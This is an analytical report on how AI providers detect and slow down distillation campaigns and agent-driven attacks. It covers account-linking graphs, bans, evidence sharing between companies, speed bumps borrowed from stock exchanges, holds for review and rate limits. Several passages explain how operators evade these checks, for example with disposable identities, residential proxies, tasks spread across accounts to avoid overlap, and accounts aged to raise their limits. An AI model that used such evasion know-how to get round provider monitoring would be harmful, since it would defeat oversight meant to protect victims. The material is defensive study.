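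Payment and network details are easier to match but also easier to change. Alibaba's first pool used disposable email addresses and paid with virtual cards, which are electronic-only card numbers that a customer can obtain in quantity. It also used residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections so that it appears to come from ordinary households. These measures cost money, but evidently not enough to stop a campaign of that size. Conversely, thousands of strangers may share a network address because they use the same university network or virtual private network (VPN).

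One way to allow for this is to give rare details more weight than common ones:

weight = log₁₀(all accounts ÷ accounts that share the detail)

On a service with a million accounts, a card number shared by three accounts would have a weight of about 5.5, while a VPN address shared by 40,000 would have a weight of about 1.4. The provider can add up the weights for each pair of accounts, but it shouldn't count the same fact twice. For example, two accounts opened from the same office will share both a network address and a time zone.

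Each request from an agent repeats the conversation so far, which gives providers another way to link accounts. If a proxy sends one step of a task through one account and the next step through another, both requests contain the same earlier steps, including the same file names and error messages. A provider that compared the requests could link the two accounts with some confidence. The test can't link accounts if each conversation stays on one account, and it would also link a developer's personal and work accounts if they moved a task between them.

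Identifying the organisation behind a pool of accounts takes more evidence than linking the accounts to each other. Anthropic says details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and similar details led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It hasn't said what those details were.

A link between accounts isn't evidence of misuse by itself. A company with 500 developers may pay with one card, use one network and run one agent product during the same working hours, so its accounts look more alike than those of a careful proxy service. But the company has no reason to hide the connection. False names and stolen cards are stronger evidence of misuse than similarity, because they show that somebody wanted the accounts to look separate.

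### Accounts that act together

Checking every pair of accounts by hand is impossible, so a provider can represent the accounts as a graph. Each point is an account, and a line joins two accounts that have acted alike often enough. A group of connected points may be a pool of accounts run by one operator.

Suppose four accounts each use the same unusual prompt four times in a day, and the provider divides the day into 144 numbered ten-minute slots.

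| Account | Slots in which it used the prompt |
|---|---|
| A | 12, 47, 63, 90 |
| B | 47, 63, 90, 118 |
| C | 63, 90, 118, 131 |
| D | 5, 28, 90, 140 |

A common measure of similarity is:

similarity = slots that both accounts used ÷ slots that at least one of them used

A and B share three slots out of five, which gives a score of 0.6, and so do B and C. A and C score only 0.33, and D scores 0.14 with each of the others. If the provider links accounts that score at least 0.5, it links A to B and B to C. These three accounts then form a group, even though A and C do not match directly, and D stays outside it.

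Coincidence is a bigger problem than this small example suggests. If accounts chose their slots at random, two of them would share at least three out of four about once in 31,000 pairs. But 10,000 accounts make about 50 million pairs, so around 1,600 pairs would match by chance on any given day. The expected number of pairs matching on two consecutive days would be only about 0.05. Real accounts would match by chance more often than this, because many customers work office hours and many scheduled jobs start on the hour. Checking whether a match repeats over days or weeks is still the best protection against coincidences.

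Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, describe SynchroTrap, a system they built for Facebook and Instagram. It compares actions such as logging in, uploading photos and following people, and groups accounts that repeatedly do similar things at around the same time. Within one month it uncovered more than two million malicious accounts and 1,156 large campaigns. The researchers reasoned that attackers find it hard to avoid this synchrony because they reuse a limited stock of computers and network addresses, and often have a deadline.

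An earlier system, *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013), looked for people who sold "Likes" for Facebook Pages. It used a graph that linked users to the Pages they Liked and recorded the time of each Like. It flagged a group as suspicious if enough users Liked enough of the same Pages, and Liked each Page at around the same time. The group could Like one Page on Monday and another on Thursday, as long as its members acted together each time.

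Beutel and colleagues also studied how many Likes an attacker who knew the rule could still place undetected. For example, seven accounts can give seven Pages a total of 49 Likes. If we assume for simplicity that all Likes fall within the time limits, and the system flags any two accounts that have two Pages in common, the attacker can place at most 21 Likes without being detected, less than half of the 49 possible.

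An AI provider can't count on imposing the same loss. A seller of Likes can't avoid overlap, because the buyer wants many accounts to act on one Page, but in distillation no two accounts need to send the same request. Anthropic says that some operators want tens of thousands of unique tasks, which they can divide among accounts without repetition. The tasks may still resemble one another in subject and format, so a provider could group similar prompts and treat each group like a Page. If it draws the groups too broadly, though, it will catch honest customers who do the same kind of work, such as a class of 200 students who paste in the same assignment at the start of a lesson.

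The Moonshot traffic would have been even harder to group, because Moonshot's customers chose the subjects. Chains in the graph can also join unrelated operators. A relay that serves a dozen customers may resemble several pools and merge them into one group. Anthropic has built tools to detect coordinated activity across many accounts, but it hasn't published their precision or recall.

### What happened after bans

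Alibaba's first pool contained nearly 5,000 accounts. When Anthropic banned it, the operators quickly moved their traffic to another pool. Anthropic also found that some of the accounts had carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a ban on one company's pool could interrupt its competitors' work too.

Other operators recovered just as easily. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts of a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries covert access to AI models, and worked with partners to take down its relay networks. The operator was back within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, the Chinese companies also use software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one.

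These experiences help explain why Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious traffic to a specific organisation instead of banning proxy accounts one at a time. Banning one account costs the operator little more than the price of a replacement, and may also show which habits the provider has noticed. If investigators identify the whole pool first, they can close every account at once and recognise the same operator when it returns. But the traffic continues while they investigate, and at Alibaba's peak each day of waiting meant nearly three million more requests.

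If thousands of accounts stop and similar traffic appears in thousands of others within hours, the same operator very probably runs both groups. Transluce used similar reasoning when it noticed that suspicious scans on urlquery.net and the activity of OpenAI's agents had dropped on the same day. Anthropic doesn't say how it found Alibaba's other pool or how far Alibaba's traffic eventually fell.

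Banning accounts cannot stop some distillation. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had collected them from apps and routing services that people used to reach the model. SenseTime needed no accounts to get that data. MiniMax allegedly set up its own proxy service through a shell company, which would let it collect conversations that other people had paid for. A provider that found the service's accounts could close them, but they would contain the ordinary work of real customers.

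Operators can also move to a different provider. Zhipu's staff tried to use Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to improve their own models' cybersecurity skills. Fable's safeguards made the results worse, so they switched to an older Claude model and to the leading model of another American company. Anthropic could see the activity on its own service, but the other company held the rest of the evidence.

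### Sharing evidence between companies

Financial regulators try to avoid guessing who controls an account. A 2013 Commodity Futures Trading Commission rule requires brokers and other firms to report who owns and who controls the larger futures accounts. A trader subject to position limits must generally combine its positions across the accounts it controls and those in which it owns at least 10%. In the stock market, the audit trail's customer code similarly links a customer's accounts across brokers. A manipulator can still trade in other people's names, and investigators must then look for shared addresses, payments between the account holders and orders that arrive together, much as an AI provider does.

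Exchanges can also share confidential information about possible manipulation through the Intermarket Surveillance Group, whose members include exchanges and regulators in many countries. If someone moves a share's price on one exchange to profit from an option on another, neither exchange's log contains the whole scheme. When they suspect this, the two exchanges can compare records through the group to find out whether the same person was behind both sets of trades.

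AI companies have started to build something similar. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023, to detect distillation. Johnson reports that OpenAI shared information about its July case with groups including the Forum and warned that other companies' models had the same weakness. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud platforms and authorities. In some of its February cases, partners who had seen the same actors on their own services helped confirm who was responsible.

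As of late 2026, AI companies are publicly known to share only warnings and technical clues about campaigns that one of them has already found. They have not announced a common customer code or a joint log. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI were still urging them to share information that would connect activity across AI providers, cloud platforms and aggregators (services that offer many companies' models through one account). The agencies argued that operators deliberately spread their work to avoid being visible in any one place.

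Sharing clues between companies helps least against the campaigns spread most thinly across accounts. A company that sees two odd prompts from each of 4,000 users may never open an investigation, so it has nothing to share. Network addresses also go out of date quickly, because the household behind a residential proxy may have nothing to do with the campaign a week later. Payment details last longer but are more sensitive. Companies could exchange scrambled card numbers, but simple scrambling would protect them poorly because a computer can try so many possible numbers.

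The larger difference is probably legal. Exchanges and brokers have to watch for manipulation and keep records that regulators can demand, while the AI companies' arrangement is voluntary and its members compete for the same customers. US stockbrokers that give clients direct access to an exchange must apply their own risk controls to those clients' orders. A similar duty on cloud platforms and legitimate aggregators would make them check who their customers are and give AI providers someone to ask about a suspicious account. It would do little about covert proxies, which already break the rules.

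### How good the evidence is

The public evidence for all of these campaigns comes mostly from the companies that say they were the victims. Anthropic hasn't published the logs, so outsiders can't check its counts or attributions. The counts are probably more reliable, because a provider can see directly that thousands of accounts sent similar requests and paid with false details. To connect those accounts to a named company, the provider has to identify who is behind a proxy service designed to hide them.

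The accused companies have said little. CyberScoop could not immediately reach the three companies named in February (*Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of trying to illicitly take Claude’s capabilities*). Alibaba did not immediately respond in June, when Anthropic first accused it in a letter reported by Reuters (*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). After the September review, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek didn't answer an enquiry sent outside office hours, according to a Taiwanese news article by 林 (2026), *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*.

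The Chinese government has answered more forcefully. When US officials accused Moonshot of copying American models to build Kimi K3, the Commerce Ministry flatly rejected the claim and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's translation of its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, for the state-run Global Times, that on 9 September the ministry called the US agencies' allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers worldwide. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a normal training method and uses it on its own models. It objects to the false accounts and the lack of permission, which the ministry's argument about common practice doesn't address.

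Independent critics have raised two objections. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how some critics in February accused Anthropic of hypocrisy, since it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This may affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but not whether the accounts were fraudulent. The researchers in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) raised the more serious objection that nobody had published evidence for the claims against Moonshot.

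OpenAI's July case gives those claims some support, because OpenAI separately concluded from its own logs that people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity. But OpenAI offered no technical evidence either, and said it was unclear whether all of the activity was related. The US agencies make similar accusations, though some of their dates conflict with the models' release dates. They write that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 that September.

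Anthropic's figures for Alibaba are also hard to reconcile. In its June letter, Anthropic counted 28.8 million requests through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In its September review, it counted more than 151 million requests between May and July, and described a main pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and another of unstated size. Even if all of the earlier requests fell in the later period, about 122 million would remain for the eight weeks after 5 June, an average of 2.2 million a day. That is possible given the peak of nearly three million. Anthropic may also have linked more traffic to Alibaba as it investigated, or changed how it decided which accounts belonged to the campaign. Which accounts are included greatly affects how active each one appears. The average is about 26 requests per account per day in the June figures and 857 at the peak in the September figures.

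## Speed bumps: delaying requests

Finding and linking suspicious accounts takes time, and an attack may be over before investigators finish. A provider could try to gain time by slowing requests down. Stock exchanges have used similar delays, called speed bumps. The first one listed in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) began in October 2013, when the US trading venue IEX started holding every order back by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). Exchanges designed speed bumps to protect slower traders from faster ones, not to detect manipulation, which limits what an AI provider can borrow.

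### How IEX's speed bump works

The same share trades on many exchanges, and a price change on one takes a moment to reach the others. Judge Rosenbaum (2026), in *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, says the journey between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey takes 185 to 341 microseconds. Traders with the fastest equipment can exploit this delay, a practice called latency arbitrage. If a share falls from $10.00 to $9.98 on one exchange, they can sell on another to someone whose $10.00 bid is now out of date, then buy the shares back for less.

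IEX's *The Speed Bump* explains that the exchange sends incoming orders through 44 miles of coiled optical fibre (38 miles before its data centre moved in 2024). Price data from other exchanges skips the coil. Suppose a price falls on another exchange and the news reaches IEX 300 microseconds later, but a very fast trader's order reaches the coil after only 200. The coil delays the order by 350 microseconds, so it comes out at 550, by which time IEX has had 250 microseconds to update the bids that follow the market price.

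IEX's software also tries to predict price changes by checking whether exchanges are changing their prices one after another. When it predicts that the best bid will fall, it makes certain orders offer worse prices for two milliseconds or until the price moves. The delay gives the software time to do this. IEX originally delayed outgoing messages by 350 microseconds too, but IEX (2020) announced a plan to cut that delay to 37 microseconds so that traders would hear about their own trades sooner.

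In *A NYSE Speed Bump You Weren't Aware Of*, IEX co-founder Don Bollerman says the delay's first purpose is to protect clients' orders from traders who know that a price is stale. The delay does very little to hinder spoofers. Michael Coscia's spoofing software took about two-thirds of a second to complete a cycle, roughly 1,900 times as long as IEX's delay, so the delay would have slowed each cycle by less than 1%.

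### What being first is worth

Failed orders never appear in the order book, so ordinary market data show who won a race to trade at a stale price but not who lost. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) therefore obtained the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. The sample covered the 350 largest UK shares over 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, contained 2.2 billion messages.

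The average share in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the next trader by 5 to 10 microseconds. A race was worth only about £2 on average, but races accounted for 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them.

Other investors pay for this indirectly. Traders who post prices expect to lose some races, so they widen the spread, the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the cost at 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value traded outside races, or about 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. They calculate that removing latency arbitrage would make trading about 17% cheaper, since the average spread cost investors just over 3 basis points. This assumes that competition would pass the whole saving on to investors, which nobody has tested on the London exchange.

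Aquilina and colleagues name frequent batch auctions as one way to remove the races. The exchange collects orders for a short period, say a tenth of a second, then treats them as simultaneous and matches them all at a single price. A ten-microsecond lead would then help a trader only if the news came in the last ten microseconds before the cut-off, about once in 10,000 times. Otherwise, traders who had seen the same news would have to compete on price.

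*Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* is about whether exchanges would adopt a better market design if researchers gave them one. They may not, because they sell fast connections, and a batch auction would make those less valuable. A speed bump needn't have that effect. In a theoretical model by Aoyagi (2021), a longer delay can make fast traders want to buy more speed.

### Delaying only some orders

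*The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) points out that a delay that applies equally to everyone doesn't change who wins a race. Traders compete to reach the speed bump first instead. IEX avoids this by letting its own price updates skip the delay. Other exchanges delay only some orders, usually those that would trade immediately against an order already waiting in the book. This gives the trader who placed the waiting order time to cancel it.

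The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced such a delay in September 2015. The exchange held most incoming orders for a random one to three milliseconds but exempted large orders that only added to the order book. Two studies of the change reached different conclusions.

Chen and colleagues found that traders used the head start to withdraw their quotes. Once orders began to trade on any Canadian exchange, about two-thirds of the shares displayed at Alpha disappeared before anyone could trade with them, up from 15% before the change. Institutional trading on Alpha fell by half. Traders who posted prices there did better, but those on other exchanges faced more of the large, well-informed orders that tend to move prices against them. Spreads across the market widened by about 0.2 cents.

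*Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) found no material change in trading costs across the market. The average trade grew by about 5% overall, and from 150 to 260 shares on Alpha. The researchers worked at Canada's central bank and the investment industry's regulator. Their data identified individual trading desks, so they could tell small investors' orders from institutions' more reliably. Like Chen and colleagues, they compared Canadian shares with similar US ones.

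Alpha changed its fees on the same day, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the delay. Chen and colleagues handled this better by comparing Alpha with a Canadian exchange that had the same kind of fees but no speed bump. The market-wide effect remains uncertain. The studies agree more about how traders reacted. Anderson and colleagues also found that Alpha's heavy users sent fewer orders to several exchanges at once. A random delay made it impossible to time those orders to arrive together.

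In July 2023, Alpha replaced the random delay with a fixed one of a millisecond, and traders quickly adjusted. Their software could now send an order to Alpha and wait a millisecond before sending the others. According to the exchange's own figures (TSX, 2023), institutions traded 87% of the shares they tried to get on Alpha, up from 75%, and small investors 91%, up from 86%. Prices also moved against the waiting orders more often after a trade, so the traders who had posted them lost some of their protection.

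The US evidence is more favourable. *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2018) examines IEX's change to a full exchange in 2016. IEX moved shares over in alphabetical order, so Hu could compare shares that had moved with those that hadn't. Trading costs fell on average, especially for shares that had traded heavily on IEX before, and traders lost less to better-informed ones. The results on how well prices reflected information were mixed. But IEX had already been delaying orders for almost three years, so Hu measured the effect of becoming an exchange with a speed bump, which may differ from the effect of the speed bump itself.

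### What regulators have allowed

US rules generally stop exchanges from ignoring a better price elsewhere if traders can get that price immediately. In 2016 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decided that "immediately" could include a very short intentional delay, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves IEX's Registration as National Securities Exchange, Updates Automated Trading Interpretation*. SEC staff put the limit at less than a millisecond.

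The SEC has been much stricter about speed bumps that delay only some traders. In 2019 the exchange operator Cboe proposed a delay of up to four milliseconds for orders that would trade immediately. Markets Media's *Everything Slow Is New Again* reports that Cboe chose this figure because it is the difference in travel time between a message sent by microwave and one sent by ordinary fibre. The SEC rejected the proposal in February 2020. CFO's *Cboe Speed Bump Runs Into SEC Road Block* (2020) reports that the agency called the delay unfairly discriminatory and said Cboe had not shown that it was "sufficiently tailored to its stated purpose". A similar plan from the Chicago Stock Exchange in 2017 had also failed to win approval.

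Later in 2020, the SEC nevertheless approved a type of order on the IEX exchange that automatically moves to a less generous price when the exchange's software predicts that the market will move. This also favours traders whose orders are waiting, but IEX delays everyone's incoming orders and changes prices only when it predicts such a move. A federal appeals court upheld the approval in 2022.

IEX has since extended the idea to options, contracts that give their owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. A change in one share's price can make hundreds or thousands of option prices stale at once. The SEC approved IEX's options exchange in September 2025 but acknowledged that its design would directly benefit some market makers more than other traders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange*. Citadel Securities, a large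 trading firm, challenged the decision and lost in May 2026. The exchange opened on 2 October 2026, according to OCC (2026), the clearing house that settles its trades.

An AI provider wouldn't need the SEC's approval to delay its customers' requests, but it should be able to explain two things that Cboe couldn't: why the delay is long enough to prevent harm, and why it should apply to some customers and not others.

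### What a uniform delay would do to an agent

Traders racing each other in London lead by only a few microseconds, so a delay of 350 microseconds matters greatly to them but is imperceptible to nearly everyone else. Attackers who use AI rarely need to beat another customer by so little. They need to act before the victim notices the break-in, which may take hours or days, so a delay would have to be far longer to matter to them.

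Suppose an agent takes *t* seconds for each step, including the model's reply and any tool it runs, and the provider adds a delay of *d* seconds. If the agent takes its steps one after another, then:

share of original speed = t ÷ (t + d)

agents needed to restore the original output = (t + d) ÷ t

If each step takes five seconds, a one-second delay reduces the agent's speed by about 17%. An operator can make up for this by running 20% more agents, for example twelve instead of ten. The extra agents cost little because the total number of requests stays the same, but a limit on simultaneous requests could stop the operator from adding them.

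More agents help when the work consists of many separate jobs, such as scanning a thousand websites. They are less useful when each step depends on the result of the last. The intrusion in which an attacker went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems took about three hours. Anthropic doesn't say how many steps it needed, but if it had been an unbroken chain of five-second steps, a delay would have had these effects:

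| Delay per request | Share of speed kept | Agents needed for separate jobs | Length of the three-hour chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 83% | 1.2 times as many | 3.6 hours |
| 5 seconds | 50% | 2 times as many | 6 hours |
| 35 seconds | 12.5% | 8 times as many | 24 hours |
| 60 seconds | 7.7% | 13 times as many | 39 hours |

A delay long enough to stretch the attack to a full day would also add almost half an hour to a harmless coding task of 50 steps. Real attacks would probably slow down less than the table shows, because tools such as network scanners can run for minutes without calling the model. A one-second delay lengthens a one-minute step by less than 2%. If a script produced the burst of requests against Perplexity, a one-second delay on the model's reply would have postponed the whole burst by one second.

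Some attackers do depend on being faster than defenders. Anthropic describes criminals who race to exploit newly published flaws before companies install the fixes. It also describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. The group's advantage came from repeating this cycle faster than defenders could respond. But security companies probably need hours or days to distribute a new detection rule, so a delay of a few seconds would make little difference here either.

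Making the delay random wouldn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues note that random delays encourage traders to send duplicate orders in the hope that one gets through quickly. Suppose an AI provider delayed each request by a random time between zero and ten seconds. A single request would wait five seconds on average, while the fastest of four copies would wait two. The customer would pay for four replies to save three seconds, and the provider would have to process all of them.

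Delays could also drive customers away. *Order-Flow Segmentation, Liquidity, and Price Discovery* (2020) models a market in which only one of two exchanges delays orders. The better-informed traders move to the other exchange, where trading conditions get worse, and overall welfare falls. An AI provider that delayed everyone's requests would risk sending attackers to a competitor, along with honest customers who need fast replies. An attacker who needed the slower provider's better model might still stay.

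### Holding suspicious requests for review

A provider can instead deliver most replies at normal speed and hold only those its detectors flag. The provider checks each command the model writes before sending it to the customer. If the command looks dangerous, another model or a person reads the conversation and decides whether to release the reply, refuse the request or close the account. The customer's software can't run a command it hasn't received, so a hold can stop an agent just before it does something irreversible, such as deleting a company's backups or publishing its customers' records.

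US brokers may soon use a similar hold. *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (Almazora, 2026) describes a proposal from FINRA, which oversees them, for a delay of ten business days where fraud is suspected. That is more than three billion times as long as IEX's delay, and it is tolerable only because it would apply to so few transactions. Few AI customers would accept a two-week wait, but many might accept an occasional wait of several minutes before a risky command.

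Without a hold, reviewers have to finish before the damage is done:

time until the flag + time for the review < time until the harm

In the three-hour intrusion, a 90-minute review that began after one hour would have ended half an hour before the attacker gained full control. If it had begun after two hours, it would have ended half an hour too late. A hold removes this deadline for any step that needs the model's help, because the agent has to wait for the reviewer.

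How much a hold would help depends on the speed of the attack. Even a review lasting a full working day could have interrupted the 34-hour theft of login tokens if the flag had come early. The attacker who used a stolen API key for three weeks left ample time for any review, but the misuse was hard to notice. But Anthropic says one breach of an enterprise software company went from first access to bulk data theft within hours.

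People can review an agent's work fairly quickly. The operators of GTG-1002 took two to ten minutes. A provider's reviewer would usually need longer, because the operators knew what they were looking for and didn't have to check whether anyone had given permission. If the customer claims to be a hired security tester, the reviewer may have to wait for the target company to confirm it, which could easily take until the next morning.

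Holding selected requests can cause less total waiting than delaying every request. Adding one second to each of a million requests makes customers wait about 278 hours in total. Holding one in a thousand of them for ten minutes causes about 167 hours of waiting, all of it for customers whose requests the detector flags. Reviewing those thousand requests would take one person about 21 eight-hour shifts. The accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba sent nearly three million requests in one day, so a large provider would have to use software for the first check and leave only the most serious or doubtful cases to people. The software could finish in seconds, but most of the customers it stopped might well be innocent.

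A long hold also warns the operator. Reply times vary, so a few extra seconds may go unnoticed, but a ten-minute wait for one command shows that the agent has attracted attention. The operator could then try again through another account or another company's model. Holding a single account is weak against an operator with many accounts, unless the provider has already linked them and can hold them together.

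A hold does not remove the access an attacker already has. A person with a stolen token can continue by hand, more slowly, while the agent waits. The provider can use the time to warn the victim, who can cancel the token, but the warning would have to come much faster than in the GTG-1002 case, where investigators spent ten days banning accounts and notifying the affected organisations.

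## Throttles, message charges and caps

A throttle limits how much any source can send in a given period, whatever the source is doing. Unlike holding requests for review, it doesn't depend on a detector picking out the right ones. Exchanges and large AI providers all use throttles, and some exchanges also charge traders who send too many orders per trade. These measures rarely stop a harmful act directly, but they can make it slower or more expensive to carry out at scale.

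### How a token bucket works

The token bucket is a common kind of throttle. Its "tokens" have nothing to do with the word fragments that models read and write, so it is clearer to call them credits. Each account has a bucket that holds at most *B* credits and refills at a steady rate of *r* credits a second. A request uses one credit, and the provider refuses it if the bucket is empty. After a gap of *t* seconds:

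credits = the smaller of B and (credits left + r × t)

Suppose a bucket holds ten credits, refills at one a second and starts full.

| Time | Credits available | Requests sent | Accepted | Refused | Credits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 seconds | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 seconds | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 10 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

The account waited 22 seconds before the last group of requests but gained only nine credits, because those filled the bucket. In any period of *T* seconds, an account can send at most *B* + *r* × *T* requests, or 3,610 in an hour here. The refill rate *r* sets the long-run limit, and the bucket size *B* sets the largest burst.

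A cruder throttle counts requests in each calendar minute. With a limit of 60, a customer could send 60 requests at the end of one minute and 60 more at the start of the next, for a total of 120 within a second or two. A token bucket with a small capacity prevents this.

After a refusal, the customer's software usually waits and tries again. OpenAI's *Rate limits* advises developers to wait longer after each failure and add a small random delay, so that many programs don't retry at the same moment. These waits change the tempo that a detector measures. An agent that runs on a fixed timer will look less regular once the provider starts refusing its requests.

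### What AI providers allow

Anthropic's *Rate limits* says that the company uses a token bucket to limit requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute on its API, the interface through which developers' software sends requests. A customer who reaches any of these limits has to wait. OpenAI also limits requests and tokens per minute. Both companies cap each customer's monthly spending and raise the limits as the customer builds up a history.

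| Provider and tier | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Spending per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Start | 4,000 | 2 million in, 400,000 out | $500 |
| Anthropic, Build | 10,000 | 5 million in, 1 million out | $1,000 |
| Anthropic, Scale | 13,000 | 10 million in, 2 million out | $200,000 |
| OpenAI, Build | 5,000 | 1 million | $500 |
| OpenAI, Launch | 10,000 | 4 million | $5,000 |
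| OpenAI, Grow | 15,000 | 40 million | $200,000 |

These were the standard limits in late 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5 and for OpenAI's Astra, Sol and Terra models. Anthropic's largest customers negotiate their own. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same request limits, but its token limits on the Start tier are a quarter as high. Google limits requests per minute, input tokens per minute and requests per day for its Gemini models. It also limits some customers' spending over a rolling ten-minute period.

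The request limits are well above the rates seen in known misuse. Anthropic allows one Start customer 4,000 requests a minute, or about 67 a second, while GTG-1002 peaked at several a second. Even Alibaba's total traffic on its peak day, nearly three million requests, averaged about 2,100 a minute, roughly half the limit. The $500 spending cap is much more restrictive. Spread over three million requests, it allows less than 0.02 cents per request, so one Start account would almost certainly have reached the cap long before the end of the day.

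Token limits are also looser for agents than they appear. Anthropic lets customers cache text that their agents send repeatedly, and cached text doesn't count towards the input limit. A customer with a limit of two million tokens a minute and 80% of its input in the cache can therefore send ten million a minute. Without this exception, long agent tasks would use up the limit very quickly, but attackers' agents also resend text and benefit just as much.

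Both companies also limit how fast traffic can grow. Anthropic sets a ceiling slightly above the customer's recent peak and raises it as usage rises. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from one million to ten million takes about an hour and a half. Like the cumulative-sum test, these limits are based on the customer's own past traffic, so they could slow a thief who suddenly sends heavy traffic through a stolen key, but not one who adds only a little.

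Subscribers who pay a flat monthly fee have separate limits. For Claude these reset every five hours and every week, and on the Max plans one allowance covers both the chatbot and Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *About Claude's Max Plan Usage*. When Anthropic introduced the weekly limits in August 2025, it expected most subscribers to its largest plan to get 240 to 480 hours a week of Claude Sonnet 4 and 24 to 40 hours of the more expensive Opus 4, according to Stark Insider's *Anthropic adds weekly limits to Claude, cites abuses* (2025). A week has 168 hours, so a subscriber could run at least one Sonnet agent continuously, but an Opus agent for less than two days. The allowances have changed since. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) describes a temporary 50% increase in Claude Code's weekly limits, with the five-hour limits unchanged.

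### Capacity limits and misuse limits

Most of these limits exist to share out computing capacity. OpenAI gives three reasons for its API limits: preventing abuse, giving customers fair access and managing the load on its machines. Its example of abuse is someone who floods the API to overload it, which is an attack on OpenAI itself. A criminal who uses the model to break into another company has no reason to flood the API and usually stays well within the limit.

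Anthropic likewise says that its limits both reduce misuse and manage capacity. The lower limits for new customers are most clearly aimed at misuse. The company says they help prevent fraud and abuse, and it raises them automatically as a customer builds up a history. This is a reasonable way to treat unknown customers, but an operator with money and a plan can get round it by opening accounts early and letting them age.

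Anthropic's weekly limits on subscriptions have more than one purpose. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the company said some people were running Claude Code around the clock, and one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Tech.co's *New Rate Limit Introduced For Anthropic’s Claude* adds that the company also wanted to stop people sharing accounts and reselling access. A weekly limit makes reselling harder because a proxy service has to buy more flat-rate subscriptions as it gains customers.

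OpenAI's advice to developers is closer to a control on autonomous misuse. A developer whose app runs on OpenAI's models may have thousands of users behind a single account, and OpenAI suggests limiting each user's activity by day, week or month. If someone exceeds the limit, the developer can cut them off or review their activity. Often only the developer can do this, because OpenAI may not be able to tell the users apart.

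### Message limits and charges on exchanges

Exchanges also limit messages, and the effect depends on whether they count by connection, account or network address. Where the limit applies to each connection, a firm can get a second allowance by opening a second connection, according to the newsletter hftadvisory. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, counts certain orders by account, so extra connections don't help. Google similarly applies its limits to a whole project, so a customer gains nothing by creating more API keys for it. But someone who opens a second account under a false name will get a second allowance on almost any service.

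Some exchanges charge for excess orders instead of refusing them. *Stochastic simulation framework for the Limit Order Book using liquidity motivated agents* (2015) cites the London Stock Exchange's 2013 price list, which allowed 500 orders for each trade and charged five pence for each order beyond that. A trader who sent 100,000 orders and made 100 trades would have paid £2,500 for the 50,000 orders over the allowance.

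A charge on the ratio of orders to trades limits waste of the exchange's capacity, but it is a poor tool against spoofing and would not have stopped Michael Coscia. On the exchange where investigators counted his orders by size, he sent about 31,600 orders and around 3,650 of them traded. That is fewer than nine orders per trade, so the London charge would have cost him nothing. The honest market maker in the earlier example, with 50 orders per trade, would have been much closer to paying. Even a charge of five pence on each of Coscia's more than 450,000 large orders would have cost him only about £23,000, and the scheme made $1.4 million.

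AI providers already charge for every request through their APIs, so misuse on a paid account costs money. The charge does not deter someone who uses a stolen key, because the victim pays. It also does little to deter misuse on flat-rate subscriptions, where an extra request costs nothing until the subscriber reaches a limit.

### Why some message charges made trading worse

Several countries introduced message charges around 2012, which let economists compare trading before and after. In April 2012, Canada's investment industry regulator began to bill firms partly by how many messages they sent. Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found that traders who relied on large numbers of messages cut back and that spreads widened. These traders included many of the market makers whose offers other investors used.

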